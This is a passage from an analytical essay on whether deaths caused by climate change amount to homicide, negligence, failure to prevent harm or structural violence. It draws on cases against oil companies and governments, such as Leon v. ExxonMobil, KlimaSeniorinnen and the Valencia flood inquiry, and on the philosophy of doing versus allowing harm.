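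The companies said something different in public. In 1990 Exxon answered a shareholder petition by saying that the facts and the projected effects were "very unclear". In 1997, then the hottest year on record, its chief executive Lee Raymond claimed that the earth was cooler than it had been 20 years earlier. In 1998 the American Petroleum Institute planned to defeat the Kyoto Protocol, the first treaty with binding emissions cuts, by making people doubt the science. The industry also paid at least 40 groups, some of which had worked for tobacco companies, to spread doubt. In the same decade, oil companies' engineers were designing platforms and refineries to cope with higher seas and stronger storms.

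The deception is evidence about the companies' state of mind, because people rarely work to hide a risk that they haven't noticed. But so much of this evidence concerns Exxon that the case against other companies is weaker. Arkush and Braman say that, for convenience, they often treat what is known about one company as if it applied to all of them, and that a real prosecutor would have to prove the case against each defendant. A scientist's memo would also not be enough on its own. For crimes such as homicide, the *Model Penal Code* generally holds a corporation guilty only if its directors or senior managers authorised the conduct or recklessly tolerated it, so it matters that Black was speaking to the Management Committee.

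### From ignorance to recklessness

Whether a company was reckless or merely negligent depends on whether it had noticed the risk, so the dates in the documents help determine which crime it might have committed.

A mill owner who burned coal in 1880 committed neither negligent nor reckless homicide. The American scientist Eunice Foote had described the greenhouse effect in 1856, but a mill owner is not careless for failing to read scientific journals. Oil companies lost this excuse in stages. After Teller's speech, a careful company would at least have asked its scientists whether he was right, and one that never asked might be negligent if the lapse was gross enough. Exxon did ask, and it had the answer on paper from about 1980. A company that has read such an answer and keeps expanding is consciously disregarding the risk.

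Because recklessness requires awareness of the risk, the company that studied the climate most carefully is the easiest to convict of it, while a rival that never hired a scientist can argue that it was merely careless. Prosecutors can partly get around this, since US courts often treat people who deliberately avoid learning something as if they knew it.

A company's early ignorance excuses the emissions it caused before it could have known better, but not its silence afterwards. If it learns that its past sales have put people in danger and doesn't warn them while it still can, it is letting its own earlier actions do harm. To charge it for that silence, prosecutors would need to show that it had a legal duty to disclose what it had learned.

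### Five possible charges

Arkush and Braman consider five grades of unintentional homicide. The names and the exact tests vary from state to state.

| Charge | What the prosecutor must prove, besides causation | How it might apply to a fossil fuel company |
|---|---|---|
| Negligent homicide | The defendant grossly failed to notice a risk of death | It ignored what its own researchers could have told it |
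| Involuntary manslaughter | The defendant noticed the risk and consciously disregarded it | It read the research and kept expanding |
| Misdemeanour manslaughter | The defendant committed a lesser crime that led to the death | It illegally misled customers or investors |
| "Depraved heart" murder | The defendant ran an extreme risk with indifference to human life | It ran a risk it had called "globally catastrophic" and attacked the science |
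| Felony murder | The defendant committed a felony that led to the death; most states require a dangerous one | It committed a fraud that put lives in danger |

The most striking of these is "depraved heart" murder, which requires no intention to kill. The standard teaching case is *Commonwealth v. Malone* (Pennsylvania, 1946). A young man loaded one bullet into a revolver, in what he believed was the last chamber that would fire, and pulled the trigger at his friend without spinning the cylinder. The gun went off and killed his friend, and a court convicted him of second-degree murder. Arkush and Braman compare the oil companies to someone playing the same game with the gun pointed at humanity, except that the companies had read detailed reports about where the bullet was.

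Malone's friend faced a large danger all at once, whereas a company's emissions add a tiny amount to the danger facing each of billions of people. Together, those small risks make some deaths nearly certain. Some states ask jurors to consider how likely the conduct was to cause death, and the answer depends on whether they consider any particular person or everyone together. If they consider everyone, they could plausibly find depraved heart murder.

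The two charges that rest on another crime look weaker to me. No state lists fraud as a basis for felony murder, though Arkush and Braman rely on states that let jurors judge how dangerous a felony was in its circumstances. The prosecutor would then have to show that the lies themselves caused deaths. Arkush and Braman call that link "readily apparent", but jurors would have to decide which laws Congress would have passed if Exxon had told the truth in 1990, and estimate who would still be alive. Involuntary manslaughter wouldn't require this proof if selling the fuel was itself reckless, and it is the charge the documents support best.

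### A useful and legal product

Most people's first objection is that running a legal business cannot be homicide when everyone depends on it and governments have licensed and subsidised it.

Arkush and Braman consider the forms this objection could take in court. The closest is necessity, the defence that someone had to choose between two evils and chose the lesser. The companies would argue that less oil means more poverty. But most states that allow the defence bar it in homicide cases and require an imminent danger. Only Nebraska and Pennsylvania have enacted the *Model Penal Code*'s broader version, and even there the courts require an immediate threat. Warning the public or gradually switching to other fuels wouldn't have made anyone suddenly poor.

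Government support is not a defence either. Entrapment applies only when law enforcement officers induce a crime in order to prosecute it. A defendant who claims to have relied on official permission must identify an official who said the conduct was legal, and no official told the companies that they could cause deaths. Arkush and Braman compare this to driving, which governments also license and subsidise, though a driver who recklessly kills a pedestrian still commits a crime. If officials are also guilty, prosecutors can charge them.

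Those defences fail, but the same objection arises earlier in the trial because recklessness and negligence both require an *unjustifiable* risk. The prosecutor therefore has to address the benefits of oil before the defence presents its case. Jurors who would reject a necessity defence might still think that heating homes in 1985 justified burning gas.

Arkush and Braman's best answer is that the companies could instead have warned people "loudly and clearly", tapered off production, and looked for solutions. Honesty would not have deprived the public of anything, because customers who knew the truth could still have bought as much oil as they thought worth the danger. So the deception is much harder to justify than the sales. But a prosecutor who relies on the deception alone can blame the companies only for the deaths that honesty would have prevented, which reopens the dispute over what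 would have happened if Exxon had told the truth.

### BP, PG&E and the remedy

The idea of convicting a company of homicide dates back to at least 1904, when a federal court accepted that a corporation could be guilty of manslaughter even though the statute's punishment was hard labour, which no corporation can perform. Arkush and Braman rely mainly on two recent guilty pleas. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010 and killed 11 workers, BP pleaded guilty to manslaughter and other federal crimes and agreed to pay $4 billion in criminal fines and penalties. In 2018 power lines belonging to Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a Californian utility, started the Camp Fire, which killed more than 80 people and destroyed over 18,000 buildings. PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

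Arkush and Braman say that climate change is far worse than these cases because it involves far more deaths, decades of research and a long campaign of disinformation. Those differences make the oil companies look worse, but others help them. Each disaster happened in one place over a short time, investigators could trace the damage to one company's equipment, and prosecutors could name the dead in an indictment. BP's rig explosion and PG&E's power line touching dry brush were also failures by their industries' own standards, whereas climate deaths result from customers burning fuel as the seller intended.

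PG&E's sentence also shows how little a homicide conviction can cost a company. The company paid a $3.5 million fine, roughly $42,000 for each count, plus $500,000 towards the investigation. The $13.5 billion for people who lost homes and businesses came from its bankruptcy settlement.

Arkush and Braman want prosecutors to use the threat of conviction to turn oil companies into public benefit corporations, which make profits but must also weigh the public good. A company restructured this way would cut production as fast as it could without causing harm, protect its workers and local economies, and invest in clean energy. Arkush and Braman don't want a sudden halt to oil production, and they rank prison for executives last among their remedies. They also have little interest in fines. They regard the 1998 settlement between US states and the tobacco companies as a warning, because it gave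 the states a share of the money from cigarettes and therefore a reason to want them sold.

Supporters of homicide charges cite Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid OxyContin, as a model for settlements with fossil fuel companies. Purdue proposed to become a company devoted to repairing the damage from opioid addiction. A federal judge rejected the 2021 plan because it would have shielded members of the Sackler family from further lawsuits. If a fossil fuel company refused to settle, prosecutors could ask courts to ban it from doing business in the state, or could seize property connected with the crime.

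They think even a failed prosecution would do some good, because it would force documents into the open and oblige companies to tell shareholders about the risk. That seems right. The restructuring looks harder to achieve, because an American prosecutor has no power over Saudi Aramco, which would readily sell whatever oil a reformed Exxon stopped selling.

### The French complaint

In May 2024, three organisations, including the ocean campaign group Bloom, and eight people affected by climate disasters filed a criminal complaint in Paris against the directors of the oil company TotalEnergies, including its chief executive Patrick Pouyanné, and its main shareholders. They alleged involuntary manslaughter, endangering the lives of others, failing to act against a disaster and damaging biodiversity. They named the people who chose the company's strategy, whereas Arkush and Braman mostly want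 to reform companies. The complaint was a request for a prosecutor to investigate and didn't charge anybody, and it has produced no conviction.

### Leon v. ExxonMobil

The most advanced attempt to hold oil companies responsible for a single death is a civil case in Washington State. In late June 2021 a heat dome, a mass of hot air trapped under high pressure, settled over the Pacific Northwest and killed hundreds of people. Scientists concluded that such heat would have been "virtually impossible" without climate change. Juliana Leon, 65, died on 28 June after being overcome by the heat in her car in Seattle. *USA*, a case summary from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, gives the cause as hyperthermia, or overheating.

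Her daughter, Misti Leon, sued ExxonMobil, Chevron, BP, Shell and three other companies in May 2025. She says they knew what their products would do to the climate, failed to warn the public and advertised deceptively. The Climate Litigation Database's *Leon v. Exxon Mobil Corp* (2025) lists the state laws involved, which cover product liability, public nuisance and claims that survive a person's death. Leon is asking for damages and court orders against the companies.

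This is a wrongful death suit, so nobody can go to prison, and the plaintiff only has to show that her account is more likely true than not. Under product liability law she doesn't have to prove recklessness, but she must connect the companies' conduct to the death of a specific woman, which is the hardest part of Arkush and Braman's case too.

The companies moved the case to federal court, but a judge there sent it back in October 2025. They then asked the state court to dismiss it, comparing it to climate suits by cities that other judges had dismissed. At a hearing in June 2026, according to Law360's *Chevron's Climate Suit Comparison Meets Skeptical Judge*, the state judge was unconvinced because this suit concerned one death in a "very specific weather event".

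On 8 July 2026 he refused to dismiss the case. The companies had argued that federal law blocks it because it is in effect an attempt to regulate greenhouse gases. *First Wrongful Death Climate Case Against Big Oil Wins Major Rulings* (2026), from the campaign group Center for Climate Integrity, quotes the court's holding that the claims are "not about regulating emissions". ConocoPhillips and Olympic Pipeline are no longer defendants.

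In ruling on the companies' request for dismissal, the judge assumed that the plaintiff's allegations were true and decided whether they would be enough to win. He has not found that any company lied, or that Juliana Leon would have survived the heat dome if they had told the truth. The two sides soon disagreed about what the suit claims. Law360's *Oil Cos. Say Estate Can't Expand Heat Wave Death Theory* reports that the companies accused Misti Leon of expanding her theory after the ruling. She accused them of misdescribing it. ExxonMobil, Chevron, BP, Shell and Phillips 66 filed their formal answers on 24 August, according to the Climate Litigation Database, and the case is now moving towards trial. Before the trial, each side must hand over documents in discovery, which may be more useful than the verdict to anyone interested in what the companies knew.

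### Should courts decide this?

Many people who think the oil companies behaved badly still don't want judges and juries to set energy policy. They argue that emissions come from everywhere, and that a jury in Seattle or Boulder shouldn't decide how much oil the world may burn.

The US Supreme Court heard a version of this argument on 5 October 2026 in *Suncor v. Commissioners of Boulder County*. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor, a Canadian oil company, in 2018 for the local costs of climate change. Drugmand (2026), in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court*, reports that Exxon's lawyer, Kannon Shanmugam, argued first that the structure of the Constitution leaves greenhouse gases entirely to federal law. The companies also say that the Clean Air Act overrides the suit, and the Trump administration supports them.

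Justice Elena Kagan asked what constitutional text and precedent supported such a rule. Chief Justice John Roberts said that people can often sue in their home state over harm from conduct in other states. Justice Brett Kavanaugh was more sympathetic to the companies and spoke of a "wall of precedents" limiting the states' role in disputes over interstate pollution. Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, replied that the case is about deception, not emissions, though Kagan suggested that Boulder's theory seemed to depend on the companies being responsible for excessive emissions.

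The justices may not decide the question. Several, including Clarence Thomas, asked whether they had jurisdiction so early in the case. Justice Samuel Alito is not taking part, so they could also split 4–4, which would leave in place the Colorado ruling that let the suit proceed. No decision had appeared by early December 2026, and KSUT's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026) reported after the argument that one was several months away.

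More than two dozen similar suits depend on the result (Kusnetz, *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*, 2026), and Leon's could fail because of it. In a Maryland case, the oil companies' lawyers described the question before the justices as whether federal law rules out state-law claims for injuries from the effects of global emissions (*Appellees' Reply in Support of Motion to Stay Proceedings*, 2026). Those injuries include deaths from heat. Suits about deceiving consumers may be safer. In November 2025 a Connecticut judge held that federal law doesn't block the state's own deception case against Exxon and let it go ahead (Bloomberg Law, *Exxon Mobil Loses Connecticut Court Bid to Scrap Climate Lawsuit*, 2025).

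Arkush and Braman expected criminal charges to avoid this obstacle, since federal courts are reluctant to interfere with state homicide prosecutions and none has ever held that a federal regulatory law displaces a general homicide statute. They are probably right about the Clean Air Act. A rule drawn from the Constitution itself would be a greater threat to such charges, because a company facing them would certainly invoke it.

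The seriousness of the objection depends on what the court would have to do. Juries routinely award damages for a failure to warn, and doing so for a bereaved daughter would be ordinary work even if the damages pushed companies to behave differently. Under Arkush and Braman's plan, by contrast, prosecutors accountable to one state's voters would negotiate how quickly a multinational company gives up oil. That is energy policy, and they don't really deny it. They justify it by arguing that the companies have blocked the legislators and regulators who ought to be making it.

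### The coal plant's owners on trial

"Reckless" may be too mild for the owners who believe the forecast of about 100 deaths. They act knowingly, so a prosecutor could charge them with murder if she can show that the plant was unjustified, or she could charge them with manslaughter instead. Manslaughter fits the owners who take a one-in-five chance of causing 500 deaths, and negligent homicide fits those who never asked about the risk.

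The case against the owners depends a good deal on what they do with the forecast. If they publish it and the government licenses the plant anyway because the region is short of power, a jury might well decide that the risk was justifiable. The licence alone wouldn't excuse them, just as a driving licence doesn't excuse a reckless driver. If they hide the forecast and tell the regulator that the science is unclear, it is much harder for them to claim that they weighed the deaths fairly against the electricity.

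The plant's owners could be morally guilty of manslaughter and still never be charged, because a prosecutor would struggle to bring the case. She would need a victim, but most of the 100 won't die for decades, and scientists may never be able to identify them. Many will die abroad, and a homicide charge in the United States covers only deaths that occur there. Prosecutors could bring 84 counts against PG&E because they could point to 84 people who had died.

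## The case for treating them as a failure to prevent harm

It is much easier to show that a government failed to prevent a death than to show that a coal plant's owners caused one, as a prosecutor would have to do to convict them of homicide. Suppose an old woman dies in a heat wave, alone in a top-floor flat. Thousands of companies and hundreds of millions of drivers each contributed a tiny amount to the warming. But the city had money for a cool room on her street and didn't open one, nobody rang to warn her, and the national government had missed its own emissions targets. None of the officials involved wanted her dead, and few of them had contributed much to the warming. But they knew that summers like this were coming and didn't do what they could to make her death less likely.

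The idea of a failure to prevent harm covers deaths that the word "killing" leaves out. By the Lancet Countdown's figures, about 200,000 of the people who died of heat in 2023 would have died without climate change. No emitter killed them, but a cool room would have helped them as much as the people who died because of climate change, and a city has the same reason to open one for both groups. The idea also gives a responsibility to countries that have emitted very little but could still warn and protect their people. And it doesn't require anyone to trace a death to a particular source of emissions.

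This case is weakest when it relies on the phrase "failing to cut emissions", which makes an activity sound like inaction. A driver who sees a pedestrian and fails to brake has done more than let the pedestrian die, and a company that fails to close its coal plant is still burning coal. "Omission" better describes people who could stop somebody else, such as legislators and regulators. Many governments are in both positions. India's government regulates coal mining and also owns most of Coal India, the world's largest coal producer.

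### Why the distinction might matter

Philippa Foot devised a pair of cases that are still central to this debate. In the first, you are driving to save five people from drowning and pass a turning that leads to another person who is drowning. You may drive on. In the second, a man is stuck on the only road to the five, and you can reach them only by running him over. Almost everyone thinks you must stop, although driving on would save five people and leave one dead in both cases. Foot argued that running the man over violates his right against interference, while driving past the turning only denies someone aid.

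Warren Quinn argued, roughly, that rights against interference are the stronger kind because your life and body are yours only if other people can't take them whenever doing so would produce a better overall outcome. Fiona Woollard's 2015 book *Doing and Allowing Harm* adds that your life would not really be yours either if morality required you to give up your time, money and organs whenever somebody else needed them more. The distinction between doing and allowing harm therefore protects people by forbidding others to impose harm on them and by limiting what they must sacrifice to prevent harm to others.

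A minister who cannot afford both sea walls and hospitals can justify choosing the hospitals, even if she knows that some people on the coast will die. She could not justify flooding a village to pay for a hospital. Someone who thinks governments mainly allow climate deaths can therefore criticise them for spending too little or choosing badly without treating every death as an outrage.

Quinn's own account is less favorable to governments than this suggests. He imagined that you have taken over a train that runs on automatic control and is on its way to save five people. A man is trapped on the track ahead, and if you brake, you won't reach the five in time. Quinn thought it would be wrong to let the train continue. Because you want it to keep moving, its movement counts as your agency, even though you do nothing to keep it going. A government that leaves its state-owned coal plants running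 because it wants the electricity is in much the same position.

### Rachels's reply

James Rachels described two cases that differ only in that one man kills and the other lets die. Smith drowns his cousin in a bathtub for an inheritance. Jones, with the same motive, watches his own cousin drown in a bathtub, ready to push the boy's head back under if he recovers. If letting die were better in itself than killing, Jones could defend himself by saying that he only stood and watched. Rachels thought nobody would take that defense seriously.

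He also explained why most of us start out believing that killing is in itself worse than letting die. Most of the killings we hear about are murders with ugly motives, while most of the cases of letting die involve doctors who stop treating a patient out of kindness. We attribute the moral difference to the killing, when it comes from the motives. On this reasoning, having "only failed to prevent the deaths" doesn't excuse a government any more than it excuses Jones, and the government's blame depends on what it knew, what it wanted and how easily it could have helped.

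One reply is that Rachels's bathtub example is a bad test because both men are so vile that we can't see a smaller difference between them. Another, which Shelly Kagan pressed in 1988, is that a factor may make no difference in one setting and a large one in another, so a single matched pair can't show that it never matters. The strongest reply changes how much Jones must sacrifice to help. If he could have saved the boy only by losing both legs, few of us would call him a murderer for holding back. Smith could not excuse drowning the boy by saying that he would otherwise have lost his legs. So the distinction between killing and letting die seems to affect how much someone must give up, and Rachels's example hides this because Jones would have lost only an inheritance by helping.

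Defenders of the distinction can therefore accept Rachels's verdict on Jones and apply it to many climate deaths. Phoning an old woman during a heat wave takes almost no effort, and a city that doesn't bother has little excuse. They disagree with him about measures that impose serious hardship. Closing a country's coal plants within five years might leave people cold and out of work, and they think a country must accept much more hardship to stop doing harm than to prevent harm that others do.

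Governments probably can't claim the same latitude as Jones, though. In a 2005 article on the death penalty, the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that the distinction between acts and omissions doesn't suit governments, because a government is always choosing among policies, and leaving things alone is one of them. Woollard's reasoning partly supports the same conclusion, because it is meant to protect a person's right to live her own life, and a ministry of health has no such life. Citizens give it money and power largely so that it will prevent harm. But the money comes from taxpayers, who do have lives of their own, so cost still matters.

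### The poisoner

All this assumes that we can tell whether someone is doing harm or allowing it, which is hard in the case of the poisoner who could still warn the drinker at noon. By Foot's test, she does harm in the morning, when she starts the chain of events, and allows it at noon, when she fails to interrupt them. A judge looking back that evening will say without hesitation that she killed him. But at noon she can't undo the poisoning. She can only speak or keep quiet, and keeping quiet looks like an omission.

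Two changes to the case change our judgment in opposite directions. Suppose first that she can reach the drinker in time only by a route on which she will lose a hand. A passer-by who knew about the tea would not have to take it. Most people feel that she does, just as she would have had to give up a hand that morning rather than poison him, so in this version her silence resembles killing.

Now suppose that warning him would be no burden, but she can either warn him or save five strangers who have eaten bad mushrooms. Nobody may kill one person to save five, so if her silence counts as killing, she must warn the drinker and let the five die. Many people think she should save the five instead. They are in just as much danger, and it seems self-regarding to abandon them just to have one fewer death on her conscience. In this case, her silence resembles letting the drinker die.

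Ingmar Persson and Jason Hanna used cases of this type, in which someone lets herself do harm, to challenge deontologists, philosophers who hold that some acts are wrong even when they would bring about the best result. If the difference between doing and allowing harm matters so much morally, a deontologist should be able to say which one the poisoner does. Charlotte Unruh's *Letting Climate Change* (2021) argues that this challenge matters outside philosophy because climate change has the same structure.

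Suppose a government paid for half of the invented coal plant. The plant closed after thirty years, but its carbon dioxide is still in the air, warming places where some of the forecast 100 people have yet to die. The government could pay for heat warnings and cool rooms there, or for removing some of the carbon from the air, but it does neither. Paying for the plant was an act and doing nothing now is an omission, but the harm is the same. The government's defenders will compare it to any other rich country that could help and doesn't, while its critics will compare it to the poisoner at noon.

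A government that burned coal wanted electricity, not deaths, so it is less like a poisoner than like a cook who mistook rat poison for sugar and put it in someone's tea. The cook isn't a murderer, but once she learns what she has done, she has more reason than a stranger to rush to help the drinker. Britain's early coal burners were in roughly the cook's position before anyone understood the risk, but the British government has known the facts for decades. Ministers have changed many times since, but a state keeps its debts and treaties when its ministers leave, and it's hard to see why it should be able to drop this responsibility.

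A government that still subsidises a working fossil-fuel plant is in a worse moral position than either the poisoner or the cook at noon, because it adds to the harm every year.

### Allowing harm, or doing it

Unruh thinks deontologists should class letting oneself do harm as a nonstandard case of allowing harm, and then explain separately why one's own agency matters. The poisoner at noon is letting the drinker die, but her silence is worse than a passer-by's because she created the danger. That explains why she must give up a hand to save the drinker when a passer-by needn't. It also leaves room for her to save the five strangers instead, as long as the extra weight of her own agency doesn't outweigh four additional lives.

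The rival solution is to class it as a nonstandard case of doing harm. By keeping quiet, she completes the killing she began in the morning, and the gap of a few hours makes no moral difference. This handles the lost hand even more easily, since nobody may kill to save a hand. It has trouble with the five strangers, and with a surgeon who has poisoned five patients and can now save them only by cutting up a sixth, healthy one for organs. If letting the five die would be killing them, the surgeon seems to face a choice between killing five and killing one, and ought to kill one, which almost nobody believes. A country whose past emissions will kill many people might use the same reasoning to justify cooling the planet by a method that would kill a smaller number of others.

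The two solutions agree about a state with low past emissions. Malawi, for example, has added almost no carbon dioxide to the air, so when its government fails to protect people from a cyclone, it allows harm in the ordinary sense. Its duty depends on what it can afford and on what any government owes its own citizens. It owes people abroad little, roughly what any poor country owes to strangers in danger.

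The two views differ on what a state such as the United States should do, having produced about a quarter of all the carbon dioxide ever released from burning fossil fuels. Suppose it has money either to protect 100 people from heat that its own past emissions have made deadly, or to save 500 children from malaria that has nothing to do with climate. If its inaction on heat would be a form of killing, it must protect the 100, because killing 100 people to save 500 is wrong. On Unruh's solution, it owes the 100 more than it owes the children, and more than a low-emitting country owes them, but saving five times as many lives may still outweigh that stronger duty.

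Unruh's solution seems better than its rival, mainly because the rival gives the wrong verdict on the surgeon's choice. Its weakness is that someone has to judge how much one's own agency adds to the duty, with no formula for doing so. A finance minister could accept all of it and conclude that the extra duty is small. The rival leaves much less room to negotiate the duty down, which is probably why campaigners who speak of climate reparations tend to sound as if they hold it.

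Both solutions also allow a high-emitting state to be guilty of something worse than standing by without being called a murderer. This is better than having to choose between "killer" and "bystander", because neither word accurately describes the government that paid for the coal plant.

### What courts ask about omissions

Judges ask whether a state had a duty to act and what a reasonable effort would have looked like, but rarely whether it did harm or allowed it.

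In the leading case, a Swiss association of more than 2,000 older women, the KlimaSeniorinnen ("senior women for climate protection"), and four individual women argued that Switzerland was doing too little about warming and that heat waves endangered their health. The European Court of Human Rights ruled for the association in April 2024. The court held in *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland* (2024) that the right to respect for private and family life includes a right to effective state protection from serious harm that climate change does to people's lives and health. The judges voted 16 to 1 on that point, according to JURIST's *ECHR rules Switzerland violated human rights in climate change case* (2024).

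Lawyers call this a positive obligation, a duty to act and not just to refrain. States must set a date for reaching carbon neutrality and a carbon budget or an equivalent, adopt intermediate targets, show that they are meeting them, and act in good time. They have little discretion over whether to pursue this goal but a great deal over how to reach it. Switzerland had never quantified how much it could still emit, and the judges found "critical lacunae" in its rules.

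Switzerland had pointed out that it produces a tiny share of the world's emissions, and implied that nothing it did would change the climate. The judges called this the "drop in the ocean" argument and rejected it. In earlier cases on positive obligations, the court had required proof only that reasonable measures could have had "a real prospect of altering the outcome or mitigating the harm", not that the harm would not have occurred "but for" the state's failure. A state also can't excuse itself by pointing to other states, since each must do its own share, according to what it is capable of.

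This test is much easier to meet than the one homicide prosecutors struggle with, but it has an obvious weakness. The earlier cases concerned local failures, where the authorities could have changed what happened to a particular person. But even if Switzerland stopped emitting tomorrow, its heat waves would hardly change. The test works for climate change only if cutting a small share of a global risk counts as "mitigating the harm". The judges evidently thought it did. They reasoned that a state's main duty here is to reduce risks, so failing to do so makes the risks worse, whether or not anyone can trace an injury to that failure.

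The European Court of Human Rights was more cautious about the association's claim under the right to life. The judges said it was "more questionable" whether Switzerland's shortcomings were life-threatening enough for that right to apply, and they left the point undecided. They also dismissed the complaints of the four individual women, who had described how heat affected them, because none had shown an intense enough exposure or a pressing need for individual protection. So the best-known ruling on a state's failure to prevent climate harm holds Switzerland responsible for inadequate rules, but not for any death. International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)* reports that the governments still monitoring Switzerland's compliance asked it for another report in 2026 because it hadn't done enough.

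In an advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, unanimously found that states have duties to protect the climate under both the climate treaties and customary international law. The UN General Assembly had requested the opinion after a campaign by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. Customary law obliges each state to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment. A state that tries hard and competently to prevent the harm meets this duty even if it fails.

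The judges said that a state may commit an internationally wrongful act if it fails to take appropriate action against emissions, and their examples included producing fossil fuels, granting exploration licences and paying subsidies. A philosopher would describe most of these as acts, but the judges treated them as forms of a failure to act. They stressed that the wrong lies in breaching the obligation, not in the emission itself. The government that paid for half the coal plant would therefore not avoid responsibility by showing that it had only failed to regulate, and its critics would gain little by proving that it had done more.

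The opinion's treatment of past emissions is also closer to Unruh's solution than to its rival. How much the judges expect of a country's climate pledges under the Paris Agreement depends partly on its past emissions, along with its level of development and its circumstances. A large historical emitter that does too little now has therefore failed in a heavier duty. But the judges also said that a state seeking compensation must show, case by case, a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the wrongful act and the damage. They thought this harder than in cases of local pollution, though not impossible. Advisory opinions don't bind anyone, so a court in a future dispute would have to decide whether a particular flood or heat wave meets that standard.

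### The late warning in Valencia

Criminal courts are far stricter about omissions, as judges in Valencia have shown since the floods of 29 October 2024, which killed 230 people in the region. Warming probably made the rain heavier, but the criminal inquiry is about the regional government's emergency alert, not emissions. The alert went out some two hours late despite early weather warnings and live news coverage of the flooding, according to Environmental Health News' *Valencia flood disaster sparks criminal probe into government response*.

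Nuria Ruiz Tobarra, the investigating judge, is examining possible negligent homicide. Her suspects are Salomé Pradas, then the regional minister in charge of emergencies, and Emilio Argüeso, her deputy. In February 2026 the judge tried to add Carlos Mazón, the regional president, who had resigned in November 2025. He had spent hours at lunch with a journalist on the day of the floods. In a 109-page document, she argued that the government's negligence went on "for long hours" while people were dying (Ara, *The judge of the dana requests to indict Carlos Mazon*). She found a "causal link" between the missing alert and the deaths, according to The Olive Press (*Judge says former president Carlos Mazon should stand trial for total negligence*, 2026).

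Mazón still sits in the regional parliament, so only the region's High Court could investigate him. In March its five judges unanimously refused, without finding that he had behaved well. According to Ara's *The Valencian High Court rejects indicting Mazón*, they reasoned that manslaughter by omission requires a specific legal duty to act, which makes the person a "guarantor" of other people's safety. Regional law gives command of an emergency to the minister, Pradas. Command, along with a legal duty to act, would have passed to the regional government as a whole only if the president had declared a catastrophic emergency, and he never did.

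The result is odd, because a president who does nothing avoids a duty he would have acquired by acting. The judges could fairly answer that nobody should go to prison for breaching a duty that no law gave him, and that the regional parliament can rewrite its emergency law. Morally, the missing statute matters much less. Mazón was the most powerful official in the region, and a call from him might have sped up the alert. Rachels would consider what he knew and how little effort a call would have taken. The High Court later dismissed appeals against its decision, according to Diari València's *TSJCV Confirms Non-Investigation of Former President for DANA and Upholds Immunity*.

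The case against his subordinates has gone further. On 13 October 2026 Ruiz Tobarra wrote that there were "clear indications" that Pradas and Argüeso could have prevented the deaths in La Torre, an outlying district of the city of Valencia. An alert telling people to move to upper floors could have saved lives, according to *La jueza de la DANA señala a Pradas y Argüeso* (Barrionuevo, 2026). The judge faulted the two officials for not knowing their own powers and for the wording of the alert they did send, according to *La jueza de la dana ve "claros indicios"* (RTVE, 2026). So part of the accusation concerns something they did badly, and the same text message can be described as a badly performed act or as an omission.

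Nobody has stood trial. In September the judge extended the inquiry by six months, citing the case's "extreme gravity" (El Plural, *La jueza de la DANA prorroga seis meses más la instrucción*, 2026). The inquiry was still open on 28 October, the eve of the second anniversary, when *Dos años después de la dana, la jueza acorrala a la Generalitat* (Marco, 2026) described Mazón as taking part in the proceedings as a kind of "potential suspect".

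Under article 11 of the Spanish Penal Code, failing to prevent a death can be equivalent to causing it if the person breached a special legal duty. That duty may come from a statute or a contract, which was the issue for Mazón, or from having created the danger oneself, as the poisoner did. The second ground fits the view that letting oneself do harm is a way of doing it. Mazón didn't cause the storm, but ten years after the coal plant opened, its owners had helped cause the heat. A Spanish prosecutor could therefore argue that their own emissions made them guarantors, with a legal duty to prevent the deaths. The prosecutor would still have to identify one of the 100 and prove that a warning, or a cool room the owners could have paid for, would have kept that person alive.

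## Two views that reject both labels: structural harm and counting deaths

Mass killing, negligence and failure to prevent harm are all accusations against somebody. Some writers think it is a mistake to look for somebody to accuse. They say the deaths come from economies that run on fossil fuel, and that people who look for a killer will find a few executives and overlook the economies. Utilitarians, who judge acts by their effect on everyone's well-being, reject the labels for a different reason. They care how many people die and how much life those people lose, and they don't think it matters in itself whether somebody killed them or let them die.

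### Violence without an attacker

The idea that a society can be violent without anyone attacking anyone comes from Johan Galtung, a Norwegian sociologist who helped found peace research. *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research* (Galtung, 1969) defines violence as whatever causes the gap between people's actual physical and mental condition and the condition they could be in with the knowledge and resources of their time. By this definition, someone who dies of tuberculosis today is a victim of violence, but someone who died of it in the eighteenth century probably was not, because nobody knew how to save them. Similarly, a life expectancy of thirty was not violence in the Stone Age but would be now.

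Galtung calls violence personal when someone commits it and structural when no particular person does. A husband who beats his wife commits personal violence. It is structural violence when a million husbands keep a million wives in ignorance, or when a society's upper class lives twice as long as its lower class. He thinks personal violence is easier to notice partly because it can be described in an ordinary sentence with a subject, a verb and an object.

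Heat deaths fit this definition well. Like the idea of a failure to prevent harm, it covers the death of the old woman in the top-floor flat whether or not warming made that summer hotter. This is a drawback for someone who wants to know what the emitters did.

Galtung defined violence entirely by its consequences, but he did not think this definition settled who was guilty. He pointed out that Judaeo-Christian ethics and Roman law both tie guilt to intention. He also warned that ethical systems that look only for intended violence may catch "the small fry" and let the big fish go. But he avoided the word "exploitation", partly because it encourages unfounded accusations that somebody planned the structure. Rebecca Solnit's claim that climate change is violence is therefore true by Galtung's definition, but it doesn't establish that anyone is guilty of murder.

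The literary scholar Rob Nixon emphasizes time in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011). He defines slow violence as harm that builds up gradually and out of sight, across many years and places, so that most people don't think of it as violence. His examples include toxic waste and wartime chemicals that keep killing people long after the war has ended and the official death count has closed. Climate change often kills this way. Camera crews came to Derna when the dams burst, but few will film a decade of poor harvests, or the extra malaria cases in a district that used to be too cool for the disease.

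Nixon is persuasive about attention, his main concern. But the slowness of a harm doesn't obviously affect guilt. A poisoner who gives small doses for a year is as much a murderer as one who gives a single large dose.

### Engels and "social murder"

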